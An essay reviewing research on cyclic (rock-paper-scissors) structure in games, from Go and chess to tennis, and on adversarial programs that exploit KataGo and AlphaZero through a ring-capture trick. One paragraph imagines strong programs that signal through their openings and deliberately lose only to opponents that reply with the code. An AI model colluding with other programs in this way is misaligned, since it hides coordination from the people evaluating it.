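Suppose each player has two early moves, each a free choice between two options, and either side can still win whatever they choose. Those two choices can encode a number from 1 to 4, so four strategies can use them to identify themselves. The strategies can then reproduce any table of results between them, such as one in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 4, with the other two pairings going either way. Each strategy encodes its own number, reads its opponent's, and looks up the result for that pair in the table. Both players then follow a sequence of moves, fixed in advance, that leads to that result, with the intended loser cooperating. With this table,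 the four strategies form a cycle.

A free choice between two options is one bit of information, and a free choice among m moves is log₂ m bits. Suppose each player can send n bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible. The theorem is that for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ players (rounded down), the game has strategies whose results against each other match the table.

For tic-tac-toe, a search through every possible position gives 5.58 bits. Since 2 to the power 5.58 is 47.8, any 47 by 47 table of results matches some set of 47 tic-tac-toe strategies.

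Go is too large to search, so Czarnecki and colleagues devised a code for it. They divide the 19 by 19 board into two halves of 180 points, leaving out the centre, and each player fills only their own half, without any captures. The message is the order in which a player fills the points. There are 180 × 179 × … × 1 possible orders, enough to encode about 1,094 bits. After 360 moves only the centre is empty and it is Black's turn. Black resigns if the table prescribes a loss for Black, or plays in the centre and captures White's entire half if it prescribes a win. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2 to the power 1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. For video games such as StarCraft, ten minutes of harmless movements at 60 a second would carry 36,000 bits.

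These are minimum figures. Rock-paper-scissors scores zero bits, because the first move decides the game, and it still has a cycle.

Nobody who wanted to win at Go would fill half the board in a coded order and then resign. Czarnecki and colleagues accept this, and they place the coded strategies in the middle of the spinning top because these strategies aim neither to win nor to lose. But their proof establishes only how the coded strategies do against each other, not how they do against other strategies, and so not how high in the top they belong. A strong program could signal by choosing between mirror-image openings, without weakening its position, and lose deliberately only to opponents that reply with the right signal. A few such programs could form a cycle and still beat nearly every opponent that doesn't know the code.

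NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, accepted *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) and published the three referees' reports on it. The first referee objected that the construction works in almost any game with enough moves, even one whose final results are filled in at random. If so, long cycles can't be what makes a game interesting. The referee also noted that the theory gives no estimate of how large the cycles are at different skill levels, which is all the hypothesis is about. Czarnecki and colleagues agree that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape, and they rely on experiments to support it.

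"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes one calculation about height. It gives the number of bits a tic-tac-toe player can still send if the player must also look a certain number of moves ahead and play accordingly. The deeper the required search, the shorter the cycle that the theorem guarantees. The calculation covers every strategy of each kind, without sampling. But it shows only that the guaranteed minimum shrinks, and the true cycles could be much longer.

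### The experiment with sampled players

Tic-tac-toe has about 10 to the power 567 strategies that behave differently, so nobody can write out its full win table. Czarnecki and colleagues built a sample instead. For each of eight small board games they created 2,000 players from standard search programs:

| How the player chooses moves | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches up to nine moves ahead, trying to win | 950 |
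| Searches up to nine moves ahead, trying to lose | 900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations | 150 |

Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by simulating how the game might continue after it. Each kind of player had 50 versions that differed only in their random numbers, which many of the players use to choose a move when their search doesn't determine one. Each pair played twice, and each player started once. After deleting players with identical results, Czarnecki and colleagues had about 1,000 left for a typical game. They sorted these into Nash clusters and plotted the size of each cluster against its strength.

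The eight games were tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The ninth case was StarCraft II, using results among 900 AlphaStar programs. All nine had the expected outline, with the largest clusters at medium strength. In 3 × 3 Go the top clusters still had several members, so even the best players needed some variety.

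Other games had different shapes. In Blotto, with 10 units to divide among 5 fields, the clusters keep growing as play improves. The fields are interchangeable, so a division such as 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 is equally good in any of its 120 orders. A player who always uses the same order is easy to beat, so a strong player has to mix all of them. Kuhn poker resembles Blotto. The disc game has no skill axis, because each player's wins and losses balance. At the other extreme, in a table that follows Elo's formula, every cluster is a single player.

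Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that games made for theorists differ from games made for players. But in all eight board games both sides see everything and move in turn, whereas in Blotto and Kuhn poker the players hide something from each other. Hidden information could therefore explain the contrast just as well as enjoyment does. StarCraft II is the only one of the nine games made for players that has hidden information, and it is also the one whose sample the researchers controlled least. Chess, which they count among the Games of Skill, was not in the experiment.

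Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original paper, later analysed the same win tables with their disc decomposition. They found Go and AlphaStar mainly transitive, unlike Blotto and Kuhn poker. This second method confirms the division between the two groups, but it does not test the spinning-top shape, because classifying a whole game does not show where in the range of skill its cycles occur.

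### How far the sample makes the shape

The choice of players makes a spinning-top shape more likely. Nearly half of the 2,000 players were built to lose, and without them there would be few players in the lower cone. The third referee pointed out that nobody designs such players in practice, and suggested that players moving at random would be a more realistic choice for the bottom. The shape would then lose its lower point and look less like a top.

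The way the sample creates variety matters even more. The 50 versions of a player differ only in their random numbers, and a player who searches further ahead relies on those numbers less. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a player who searches nine moves ahead sees every game through to its end and never has to guess. Its 50 versions play alike, and only one remains after duplicates are deleted. The same happens to players who search nine moves ahead in order to lose. Shallow searchers, who are neither very good nor very bad, keep most of their 50 versions. This sample would therefore narrow somewhat at both ends whatever the game was like.

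None of AlphaStar's programs were made this way or tried to lose, and Czarnecki and colleagues attribute their lower cone to the training process. Each new program learned to beat the earlier ones, which never had a chance to learn a defence, so the first programs lose to nearly everyone, as programs designed to lose would. Czarnecki and colleagues would expect StarCraft II to show only the upper cone if the sample of weak players were fairer. The 20 AlphaStar programs that Vadori and Savani analysed show the same shape on a smaller scale, but they come from the same training process.

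The first referee also asked whether a table of random results would produce the same bell curve. If a fair coin decides every pairing, most players do beat about half of the others, but the clusters have a different outline. The equilibrium of such a table uses about half of the players on average, the next one uses about half of the remainder, and so on, which makes the body widest at the top.

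Czarnecki and colleagues tried a random table in which the margin between two players is the difference in their skills plus a random amount for that pair. If the skills follow a bell curve, the result is a spinning top. They explain that when the random amounts are small, only players of similar skill can share a cluster, and there are more such players in the middle of a bell curve than at its ends. In this model, the width at each level follows the number of players sampled there. When they added random amounts to an Elo table with evenly spread ratings, the clusters grew along the skill axis and there was no top. The two models also differ in other details, but the comparison suggests that a top-shaped plot can come from the distribution of skill in the sample.

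Czarnecki and colleagues invented a game small enough to list every strategy, so they didn't need to sample. Two players take turns at a switch that both can see. On each turn, a player may flip the switch, leave it alone, or end the game by naming its position, and a correct answer wins. The players have to name the position after at most three turns each. The game has 161 strategies. Its clusters reach a size of 40, while the theorem guarantees only a cycle of four, and the outline is shaped like a spinning top. This is the cleanest evidence that the shape can belong to a game and not just to a sample. However, the game does little to support the link with enjoyment, because whoever moves first can win immediately by looking at the switch and naming its position.

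The third referee found it hard to imagine a game of skill with any other shape. An hourglass-shaped game, for instance, would need many ways to play very well or very badly and few ways to be mediocre. If other shapes are that implausible, finding a spinning top in nine games is less impressive than it sounds, although Blotto shows that a game can fail the test. Czarnecki and colleagues had drawn a skewed bell curve with five adjustable numbers through each set of cluster sizes without reporting a measure of fit, and the second referee asked how well the curves fitted. The referee thought the curve was very close for 4 × 4 Quoridor and not very good for AlphaStar.

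Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, object that all the players were artificial. Weak programs, such as a chess engine with its search cut short, play badly in different ways from weak humans. But their own data from human chess showed a similar shape, as did the data on xiangqi (Chinese chess) in *JiangJun* (2023). The next section examines both.

### Similar players and narrow ends

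A rival explanation for the scarcity of cycles among strong players is that these players are similar to one another, whatever their skill. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) studies games in which a small change in a player's traits makes only a small change in their results. When players in such a game are similar, the advantage of one over another is close to a linear function of the difference in their traits. A linear function of this kind is a difference of ratings, so it cannot produce cycles. Any cycles must come from the curvature that the linear approximation leaves out, and that curvature matters less the more similar the players are.

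Cebra and Strang work out how fast this happens. If the spread of traits halves, the squared size of the transitive part falls to about a quarter and that of the cyclic part to a sixteenth or less, so the ratio of cyclic to transitive falls to about a quarter or less. But if the players gather around an equilibrium where no small change in any direction is an improvement, the straight-line part vanishes, and cycles can persist however similar the players become.

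This would explain a narrow top among similar programs that share a design and a training method. It would also mean that one strong player of a very different kind could bring the cycles back. Cebra and Strang mention that Go, long thought highly transitive, now has programs that beat superhuman opponents but lose to amateurs.

Balduzzi and colleagues had already pointed out that paper looks like the better strategy in a pool that contains rock and paper but not scissors. More generally, a player who seems outclassed may be part of a cycle whose other members are missing from the pool. Similarly, the upper part of a sampled top may look narrow only because the sample lacks the players who would widen it.

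### What cluster size measures

Cluster size is only one way to measure width, and it can be too large or too small.

The cluster is too large when players draw. Three perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw with one another, so any mixture of them is an equilibrium, including one that uses a single player. To get a unique answer, Czarnecki and colleagues always take the equilibrium that spreads its choices most evenly, which here uses all three. The cluster therefore has three players, as it does for rock, paper and scissors, even though none of these players beats another. They acknowledge that this rule can make the top of the body wider than it needs to be, and that choosing the most concentrated equilibrium would give a sharper point. This effect makes the top look wider in their plots than it is.

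Cluster size understates the amount of cycling when a cycle runs through more than one cluster. Suppose rock, paper and scissors are joined by a specialist who always beats rock and always loses to the other two. Against an even mixture of the original three, the specialist wins a third of the games and loses two thirds, so the equilibrium leaves the specialist out. The clustering then puts rock, paper and scissors in a cluster of size 3 and the specialist in a cluster of size 1 on a lower level, even though the specialist beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beat the specialist.

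Counting cycles directly avoids this problem. Czarnecki and colleagues, and later Sanjaya and colleagues, also counted the three-player cycles that pass through each strategy, which a computer can do quickly even for a large table. Longer cycles are much harder to count. In a fully known table, the number of three-player cycles is the more direct measure of how often A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Cluster size is closer to the number of different styles a strong player has to be ready for.

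### Self-play and the size of the population

The second use concerns how programs are trained. In self-play, a program trains against the latest version of itself, and each new version learns to beat the one before. As Balduzzi and colleagues explain, this assumes that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones, which is true in a transitive game but not in rock-paper-scissors. There, a program that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it beats its last opponent each time but ends where it began. Training against a whole population of opponents can break the cycle, because a program can't beat rock, paper and scissors together by switching from one to the next.

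For layered games, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a population at least as large as the widest layer must keep moving up through the layers if, at each step, a new strategy that beats every member replaces one of them. The new strategy can't come from below the highest layer in the population, because it has to beat the members from that layer. It can come from that same layer only a limited number of times, because it must beat all the strategies already there from that layer. A population that starts above the widest layer can be smaller.

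In the five-strategy example, suppose we always choose the weakest newcomer that qualifies. A population of one goes from the novice to rock, then to paper, scissors and rock again, and never reaches the champion. A population of two starts with the novice and rock. Paper beats both and replaces the novice. Only the champion beats both rock and paper, so it joins next. The proof requires a population of three here, the size of the widest layer, but two are enough.

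Czarnecki and colleagues ran this kind of process on their sampled win tables, requiring a newcomer only to beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the games from the main experiment. The larger the population, the stronger it got before it became stuck in a cycle. Above a critical size, which varied by game, populations reached the best strategy in almost every case. A population of one was enough in the Elo table, but no population was large enough in the disc game. Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the test with win tables from online chess, in which each "strategy" was a band of player ratings. The process succeeded with populations of 50 or more, and the Nash clusters were never much larger than 50.

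The critical population size need not equal the size of the largest Nash cluster, and Sanjaya and colleagues give two reasons. First, if a population contains an entire Nash cluster, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher cluster, but the population may not go on to cover that next cluster. Second, the proof about population size applies to layered games, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and Nash clusters do not have to meet that condition. Both experiments also differed from real training because they picked ready-made strategies from a table, always the weakest that qualified. A real learning program has to find its next strategy and may find a much better or much worse one.

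A recent experiment with real search for new strategies also supports this. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, the model wrote and revised programs until it had a new champion against the earlier ones. When each new champion had to face the last ten champions instead of only the last one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%.

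Kumar and colleagues also tested their programs against 294 written by people. Programs that had evolved for a single round, each against one opponent, could together beat or draw with 283 of the 294, but a typical one beat only about 28%. This fits a wide middle, with many specialists and no all-rounder. Over more rounds, the champions did better against the human-written programs, and champions from separate runs came to behave more alike, as expected if the top is narrow. The method may have contributed to this, because each new champion joins a growing list of opponents. The task therefore changes less from round to round, which puts less pressure on later champions to differ.

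Czarnecki and colleagues argue that because the top is narrow, a program that starts high up, by copying human experts or searching many moves ahead, has fewer styles to cope with and needs less elaborate training. This would explain why AlphaGo could manage with self-play, while AlphaStar needed a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. However, they infer how much of the top each project had to explore from how elaborate its training was, so the training methods can't also confirm the explanation. The first referee wanted to see the idea tested, and the third complained in the NeurIPS report that the paper contained hints of better training methods but didn't provide one. A developer also can't simply look up the population size that a new game requires, because finding the widest layer means searching the entire game. Anyone who could do that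 could compute perfect play directly and wouldn't need to train a population.

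## What records of human play show about cycles

Researchers can make two programs play each other thousands of times, but most pairs of human players have rarely or never met, and a few lucky results can look like a cycle. Suppose three equally good players each play one game against each of the others, with no draws. The three games have eight equally likely outcomes, and in two of them every player wins once and loses once, which makes a cycle. Chance alone therefore produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

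Unequal players produce false cycles too. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, consider a group in which the better player wins each match with the same probability p. Any three players, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from best to worst, can form two cycles. In one, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, so two favourites win and one loses, which has a probability of p × p × (1 − p). In the other, one favourite wins and two lose, which has a probability of p × (1 − p) × (1 − p). The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p).

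If the players meet more often, we can go by who won most of their games. This is how often three players would then form a false cycle:

| Better player's win rate | 1 game per pair | 11 games | 101 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 25% | 23% | 13% |
| 60% | 24% | 19% | 2% |
| 75% | 19% | 3% | 0% |

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting three-player cycles to measure how far a set of results is from a ranking. The count is still in use, but it doesn't separate luck from real rock-paper-scissors relationships between players. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a league in which a third of the players are "rock", a third "paper" and a third "scissors", with coin tosses deciding games between players of the same type. If the league is large, three random players are all of different types two times in nine, and then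 they always form a cycle. They are all of the same type one time in nine, and then they form a cycle a quarter of the time. If only two are of the same type, they never form a cycle. Overall, one in four trios forms a cycle, the same as in a league where a coin decides every game. Distinguishing the two leagues requires repeat games between the same players.

### Chess players grouped by rating

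Sanjaya and colleagues collected more than a billion games from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). They treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy, so a game between any two players counted as a game between their bands. For each pair of bands, they averaged the results separately for White and Black, then took the mean of the two averages to cancel the advantage of moving first. If the sample had no games for one of the colours, they used the result the Elo formula predicts.

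The win tables use far fewer than a billion games. Sanjaya and colleagues drew 120,000 Lichess games from each month because the first month in the archive had little more than that, so a table for one year uses about 1.4 million games.

Two measures of cycling are the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-band cycles that pass through each rating band. Both peak at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fall towards either end of the rating scale, as the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. The pattern is the same for every year of Lichess games from 2013 to 2020 and for the FICS games of 2019.

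A cycle of rating bands is hard to interpret because each band contains players of many styles. If two bands each had equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, their average result would be even, and the table would not show the cycles between individuals. Once styles average out, neighbouring bands differ only slightly in strength, and luck can easily reverse the result. If two bands are ten points apart, the higher one has an expected Elo score of 51.4%. Without draws, it would take nearly 5,000 games to distinguish this reliably from an even score. A band in the middle of the scale has close neighbours on both sides, so it has more chances to be part of a false cycle than a band at either end.

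The filled-in results could narrow the ends further, because games are scarcest at very low and very high ratings, and three bands whose results all come from the Elo formula can't form a cycle. But pairs of bands with few games also have the noisiest results, which would add false cycles at the ends. Drawing every result at random from the Elo formula, with as many games for each pair of bands as in the real data, and counting the cycles would show which effect is larger. Sanjaya and colleagues report no such comparison. The agreement between years can't replace it, because they built every table the same way and any bias would recur.

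Sanjaya and colleagues also argue that cycles hold players back. Because a player rated 1500 would have to learn to beat many different styles, the researchers recommend studying a wider range of openings. Their evidence is that most players' ratings lie between 1300 and 1700, where cycling peaks, and that players on chess forums complain of being stuck there. But any bell-shaped distribution is crowded in the middle, and Lichess starts newcomers at 1500. The researchers call cycling one potential cause of players getting stuck. Testing this would require following individual players over time and comparing how fast they improve at different ratings.

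*JiangJun* applies the same method to just over 10,000 games of xiangqi from the site PlayOK. Again, the Nash clusters are largest at middle ratings, and the three-band cycles are most common among bands that beat 40% to 60% of the others. This is much weaker evidence than the chess data, because even 50 bands would make 1,225 pairings, with an average of about eight games each.

*JiangJun* also reports a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program, with winning rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games for each pair. The 54% result is the weakest evidence for the cycle, because a program playing an equal opponent would score at least that well in 100 games about one time in four.

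### Elite players who have met many times

Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players instead of rating bands. They used 4.7 million Lichess games from August 2019 to May 2020, in which players rated at least 2400 faced players rated at least 2200. The more than 40,000 players could form about 800 million pairs, so fewer than one pair in 170 can have met. To reduce the noise, they kept only pairs that had met many times. They then fitted a single disc game, the model that gives each player two numbers.

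For chess, the fitted disc game was fully transitive when it included only pairs of players with more than 80 encounters, and largely transitive with cutoffs of 60 and 70. In the same analysis of 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games between 20,000 players, StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess even with a cutoff of 200 encounters.

"Fully transitive" describes only the largest disc game. Smaller disc games could still change the favourite in some pairs, and Bertrand and colleagues did not count the cycles in the win table. The cutoff removes false cycles, but it also hides any real cycle of three players unless all three pairs have met more than 80 times. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their test can't detect any failure of additivity if the pairs that have met form no closed loops.

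The comparison with StarCraft II has problems of its own. Players choose among three "races" with different units, and Bertrand and colleagues pooled the games regardless of race, which could hide cycles between races. On the other hand, it takes two players a long time to play each other 200 times, and changes in their form over that time could create apparent cycles. The result matches what experts believe about the two games, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the games themselves.

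The two chess studies do not contradict each other. Bertrand and colleagues compared individual elite players, all rated 2200 or higher, while Sanjaya and colleagues compared averages of large groups and found the most cycling at far lower ratings. Both results would make sense if chess had many cycles among average players and few among strong ones, or if it were nearly transitive at every level and the peak in the middle came from luck and the way the tables were built. Results from pairs of players rated around 1500 who have met more than 80 times could help to settle this, but neither study examined such pairs. Bertrand and colleagues chose elite players partly because they meet more often.

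### Tests in tennis, fencing and basketball

Tennis has a famous apparent cycle. Clegg and Cartlidge (2025), in *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, report that Rafael Nadal won 24 of 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. They attribute the cycle to playing style. Nadal's high topspin troubled Federer's one-handed backhand, and Davydenko's flat, early hitting worked well against Nadal on hard courts. Their explanation may be right, but the cycle depends on a 6–5 record. Even if Nadal had been a 55% favourite in each match, Davydenko would have had a better than one in three chance of winning at least six of the eleven.

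Clegg and Cartlidge then analysed about 40,000 matches from the top levels of the men's and women's tennis tours between 2012 and 2025. Among groups of three players who had all met, 12.4% of the men's groups and 13.9% of the women's formed cycles. These shares are about half of what coin tosses would produce, although Clegg and Cartlidge call cycles common in tennis. Two thirds of the pairs that had met had played each other only once.

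Their more informative test uses matches in which the rating favourite had lost most of the earlier meetings. The ratings came from Weighted Elo, a version of Elo that also takes account of the games won within each match. If past meetings reflected a real clash of styles, knowing who had won most of them should have improved the forecast, but it made no significant difference. Clegg and Cartlidge had also built a neural network that could represent cycles, and it didn't help in these matches either. Combining it with Weighted Elo did improve the forecasts overall, but the gain was largest in matches between players with no opponents in common, so it can't have come from three-player cycles. With so few meetings per pair, some real cycles may have gone unnoticed.

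Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests*, compared the number of cycles with the number expected by chance. For each year of tennis or fencing matches, they randomly drew a new winner for every match, using the probabilities predicted by the players' ratings. In both men's tennis and men's sabre, the real matches had fewer three-player cycles than the simulated ones. This result is hard to reconcile with their comment, based on the number of cycles, that upsets in tennis are surprisingly frequent.

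However, the simulations probably contain too many cycles. The ratings come from earlier matches and are only a rough measure of a player's current strength, so the predicted probabilities are closer to 50% than the true ones. This error could hide a moderate number of real cycles. In sabre, the ratio of actual to simulated cycles was higher in the elimination rounds than in the opening pools, which Asztalos and colleagues attribute to more upsets.

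Counting cycles is also a weak way to find them. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 competitors who met ten times each and gave a few of them real cyclic advantages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Kendall–Smith count detected these advantages in only 8% of trials. Their test, which adds up the squared differences between the actual results and those that ratings predict, detected them in 82%.

They applied this test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), from 2015–16 to 2024–25, leaving out the pandemic-disrupted season. The additive model failed in all nine. If the model were correct, results this far from it would occur less than one time in a thousand in eight of the seasons, and about one time in 22 in 2023–24. This is strong evidence that one rating per team leaves something out, but the cause need not be cycles, since the model also has no term for factors such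 as home advantage, injuries and trades during the season.

To identify the teams involved, Singh and Davidov looked for three-team cycles, counting a team as beating another if it won at least half of their games. A 1–1 split therefore counts as a win for both teams. Such splits are common because teams from different conferences meet only twice a season. Under this generous rule, 12 of the 30 teams were in a cycle in 2023–24.

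If the cycles came from lasting differences in style, many of the same teams should appear each year. Singh and Davidov measured the overlap between two seasons by dividing the number of teams on both lists by the number on either. The overlap averages about 0.3, compared with about 0.25 for two random lists of 12 teams. Teams change their players and coaches, so even real cycles might not last, but the lists give little reason to think these cycles were real.

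### Strategies missing from the records

Even a complete record would contain only the strategies that people choose to play. Players give up styles that lose too often, and those who keep losing to the same opponent look for a way to win. Records therefore miss many of the cycles that would exist if everyone kept to a fixed strategy.

Matchmaking hides other cycles. As Bertrand and colleagues point out, low-rated and high-rated players seldom meet on Lichess. Suppose a player had a style that beat opponents rated 2500 but lost to most beginners. The player's rating would settle near 1000, so they would almost never face 2500-rated opponents. The elite database would not include the player, and the table of rating bands would use the Elo formula in place of the missing results, giving the player about a 1 in 5,600 chance of beating a 2500-rated opponent.

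## How a weak player can beat a much stronger one

Researchers have trained a Go program that beats one of the world's strongest Go programs but loses to amateurs. Records of human games are unlikely to include a player who beats experts but loses to beginners. The program can win because a strong player's high average score against a field of opponents doesn't guarantee a good score against the one opponent best prepared for it.

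### Best responses and exploitability

The best response to a player is the strategy that scores highest against that player, regardless of how it does against others. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. In longer games, a best response can be very narrow. Suppose a chess program always makes the same move in the same position. Anyone who has seen it lose once can beat it every time by memorising and repeating the winner's moves, without knowing anything else about chess. Those moves would not help the same person against an opponent who chose a different third move.

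A best response to one opponent needs good moves only in the positions that arise against that opponent. A program trained to beat that opponent gets no reward for playing well in other positions, so it can lose to much weaker players.

A player's exploitability is how much more a best response scores against them than it would against a perfect player. If both sides take each role equally often, two perfect players average 0.5 points per game, so exploitability is the best response's score minus 0.5. It is 0.5, the maximum, for someone who always plays rock, 0.125 for the earlier mixture that plays rock half the time (paper scores 0.625 against it), and zero for the even mixture.

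*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) explains why nobody can calculate a Go player's exploitability exactly. The calculation may have to go through the whole game tree. Researchers have done this for a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. They can instead train an opponent against a fixed player. The best possible opponent would score at least as much as the trained one, so each successful attempt sets a minimum for the player's exploitability. If the trained opponent fails, the player may still be exploitable, because a better opponent may exist.

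### A pool with an exploiter in it

Here is an invented win table for three players:

| | Strong | Middling | Exploiter | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | – | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| Middling | 0.01 | – | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Exploiter | 0.97 | 0.05 | – | 1.02 |

Strong and Exploiter win the same share of their games in a long round robin, so Elo rates both at about 1505 and Middling at about 1491. These ratings predict that Strong will win 50% of its games against Exploiter, but it actually wins 3%. The other predictions are nearly as bad: 52% for Strong against Middling instead of 99%, and 48% for Middling against Exploiter instead of 95%.

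Strong gets nearly all its points from Middling, and Exploiter gets nearly all its points from Strong, so their ratings would move apart if the pool contained more players like Middling. Exploiter beats Strong but is not hard to beat itself. The table shows exploitability of at least 0.47 for Strong, 0.49 for Middling and 0.45 for Exploiter.

### KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search through possible continuations. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home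 computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. That sample is small, but the true loss rate is probably between 58% and 83%.

The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic adversary because of the ring on the board, and the name is unrelated to rock-paper-scissors cycles.

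Amateurs beat the adversary without special preparation. One of the researchers, a Go novice, won with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put the adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. In these games, the adversary's search modelled its opponents as KataGo, although people play differently. Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games with a better model of people, because it also does much worse against some other versions of KataGo.

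KataGo's superiority over people, the third side of the triangle, seems obvious, but its size is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated it through a chain of programs. They started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. They then added and subtracted Elo gaps to get from ELF OpenGo to an early version of KataGo, and from there to the version they attacked. This gave that version, with 512 search steps per move, a rating of about 4500, more than 600 points above the top human. The estimate is valid only if Elo gaps add up among very strong programs, an assumption that Wang and colleagues acknowledge and that their main result gives reason to doubt.

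A recent match gives more direct evidence. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the rules gave Shin a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, limited KataGo to 20 seconds per move, and stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns. Even so, Shin lost the first game heavily and, during the second, thought he might lose again.

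A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games and copied its trick. Without computer help, the expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the KGS Go server, then beat it again after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. With a nine-stone head start, a human professional would expect to beat any human or machine.

### In what sense the adversary is weak

A program could beat KataGo without exploiting anything, simply by being better at Go, for example because it was trained for longer or more efficiently. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A program that was better at Go all round would not lose to amateurs, so the cycle shows that the adversary wins through a specific weakness in KataGo. They also tracked how much computation the adversary used for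 training and search, to rule out a win by sheer computing power.

The adversary is weak only as a general Go player. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor used for machine learning, or 14% of the 15,881 days that Wang and colleagues estimated as a minimum for training KataGo. The share is 10% under a later estimate of KataGo's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps.

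The adversary also had privileged access to KataGo, because the team could run KataGo's network on any position, though they could not inspect its internal settings. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary's search used KataGo's network instead, so it could plan for KataGo's likely moves. During training, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to a later one whenever it was winning often enough, and finally faced the latest version with increasing amounts of search. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so unlike a person, it could not learn from its defeats.

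The first weakness this training uncovered was closer to a technicality. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo played without search. Once KataGo had a rule against early passing, the adversary won none of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with this rule, and the new adversary learned to use the ring.

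The ring was hard to find, but FAR.AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the trick as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the trick to beat several other programs. Those percentages are small, but the best human players almost never beat these programs in ordinary play.

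### An exploiter for AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had independently developed a similar method. They first tested it on games small enough to calculate the best response exactly, and in most cases their trained exploiter gained at least 95% of what that response would. They then trained exploiters against two versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play. The versions differed in how their networks learned to judge positions.

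| | Wins against the other version | Loses to its exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Original training method | 23% | about 20% |
| Alternative training method | 77% | about 40% |

A developer who compared the two versions only with each other would choose the second, which is about 207 Elo points stronger but lost more often to its exploiter.

However, these exploiters were far from the best possible. When Timbers and colleagues trained them in stages, against AlphaZero with gradually more search, their win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% without search and 65% with the full 800 search steps. The gap between 20% and 40% may therefore reflect how easy each version's weaknesses were to find, rather than how often it could be beaten.

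The conference paper also reports no games between the exploiters and weaker players, so it doesn't show a complete three-way cycle like KataGo's. It is unclear how strong this AlphaZero was. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating by adding Elo gaps from older programs with known human ranks. They got 3174, 3419 or 3813 depending on the starting point, which would place it anywhere from about 300th in the world to nearly the best.

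### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a few of its training games, at first fewer than one in a thousand, from positions where the ring trick was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won, even when KataGo used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different ring.

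Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the table, the last column gives the adversary's training computation as a share of its target's:

| Target | Adversary's method | Target's search steps | Adversary's win rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
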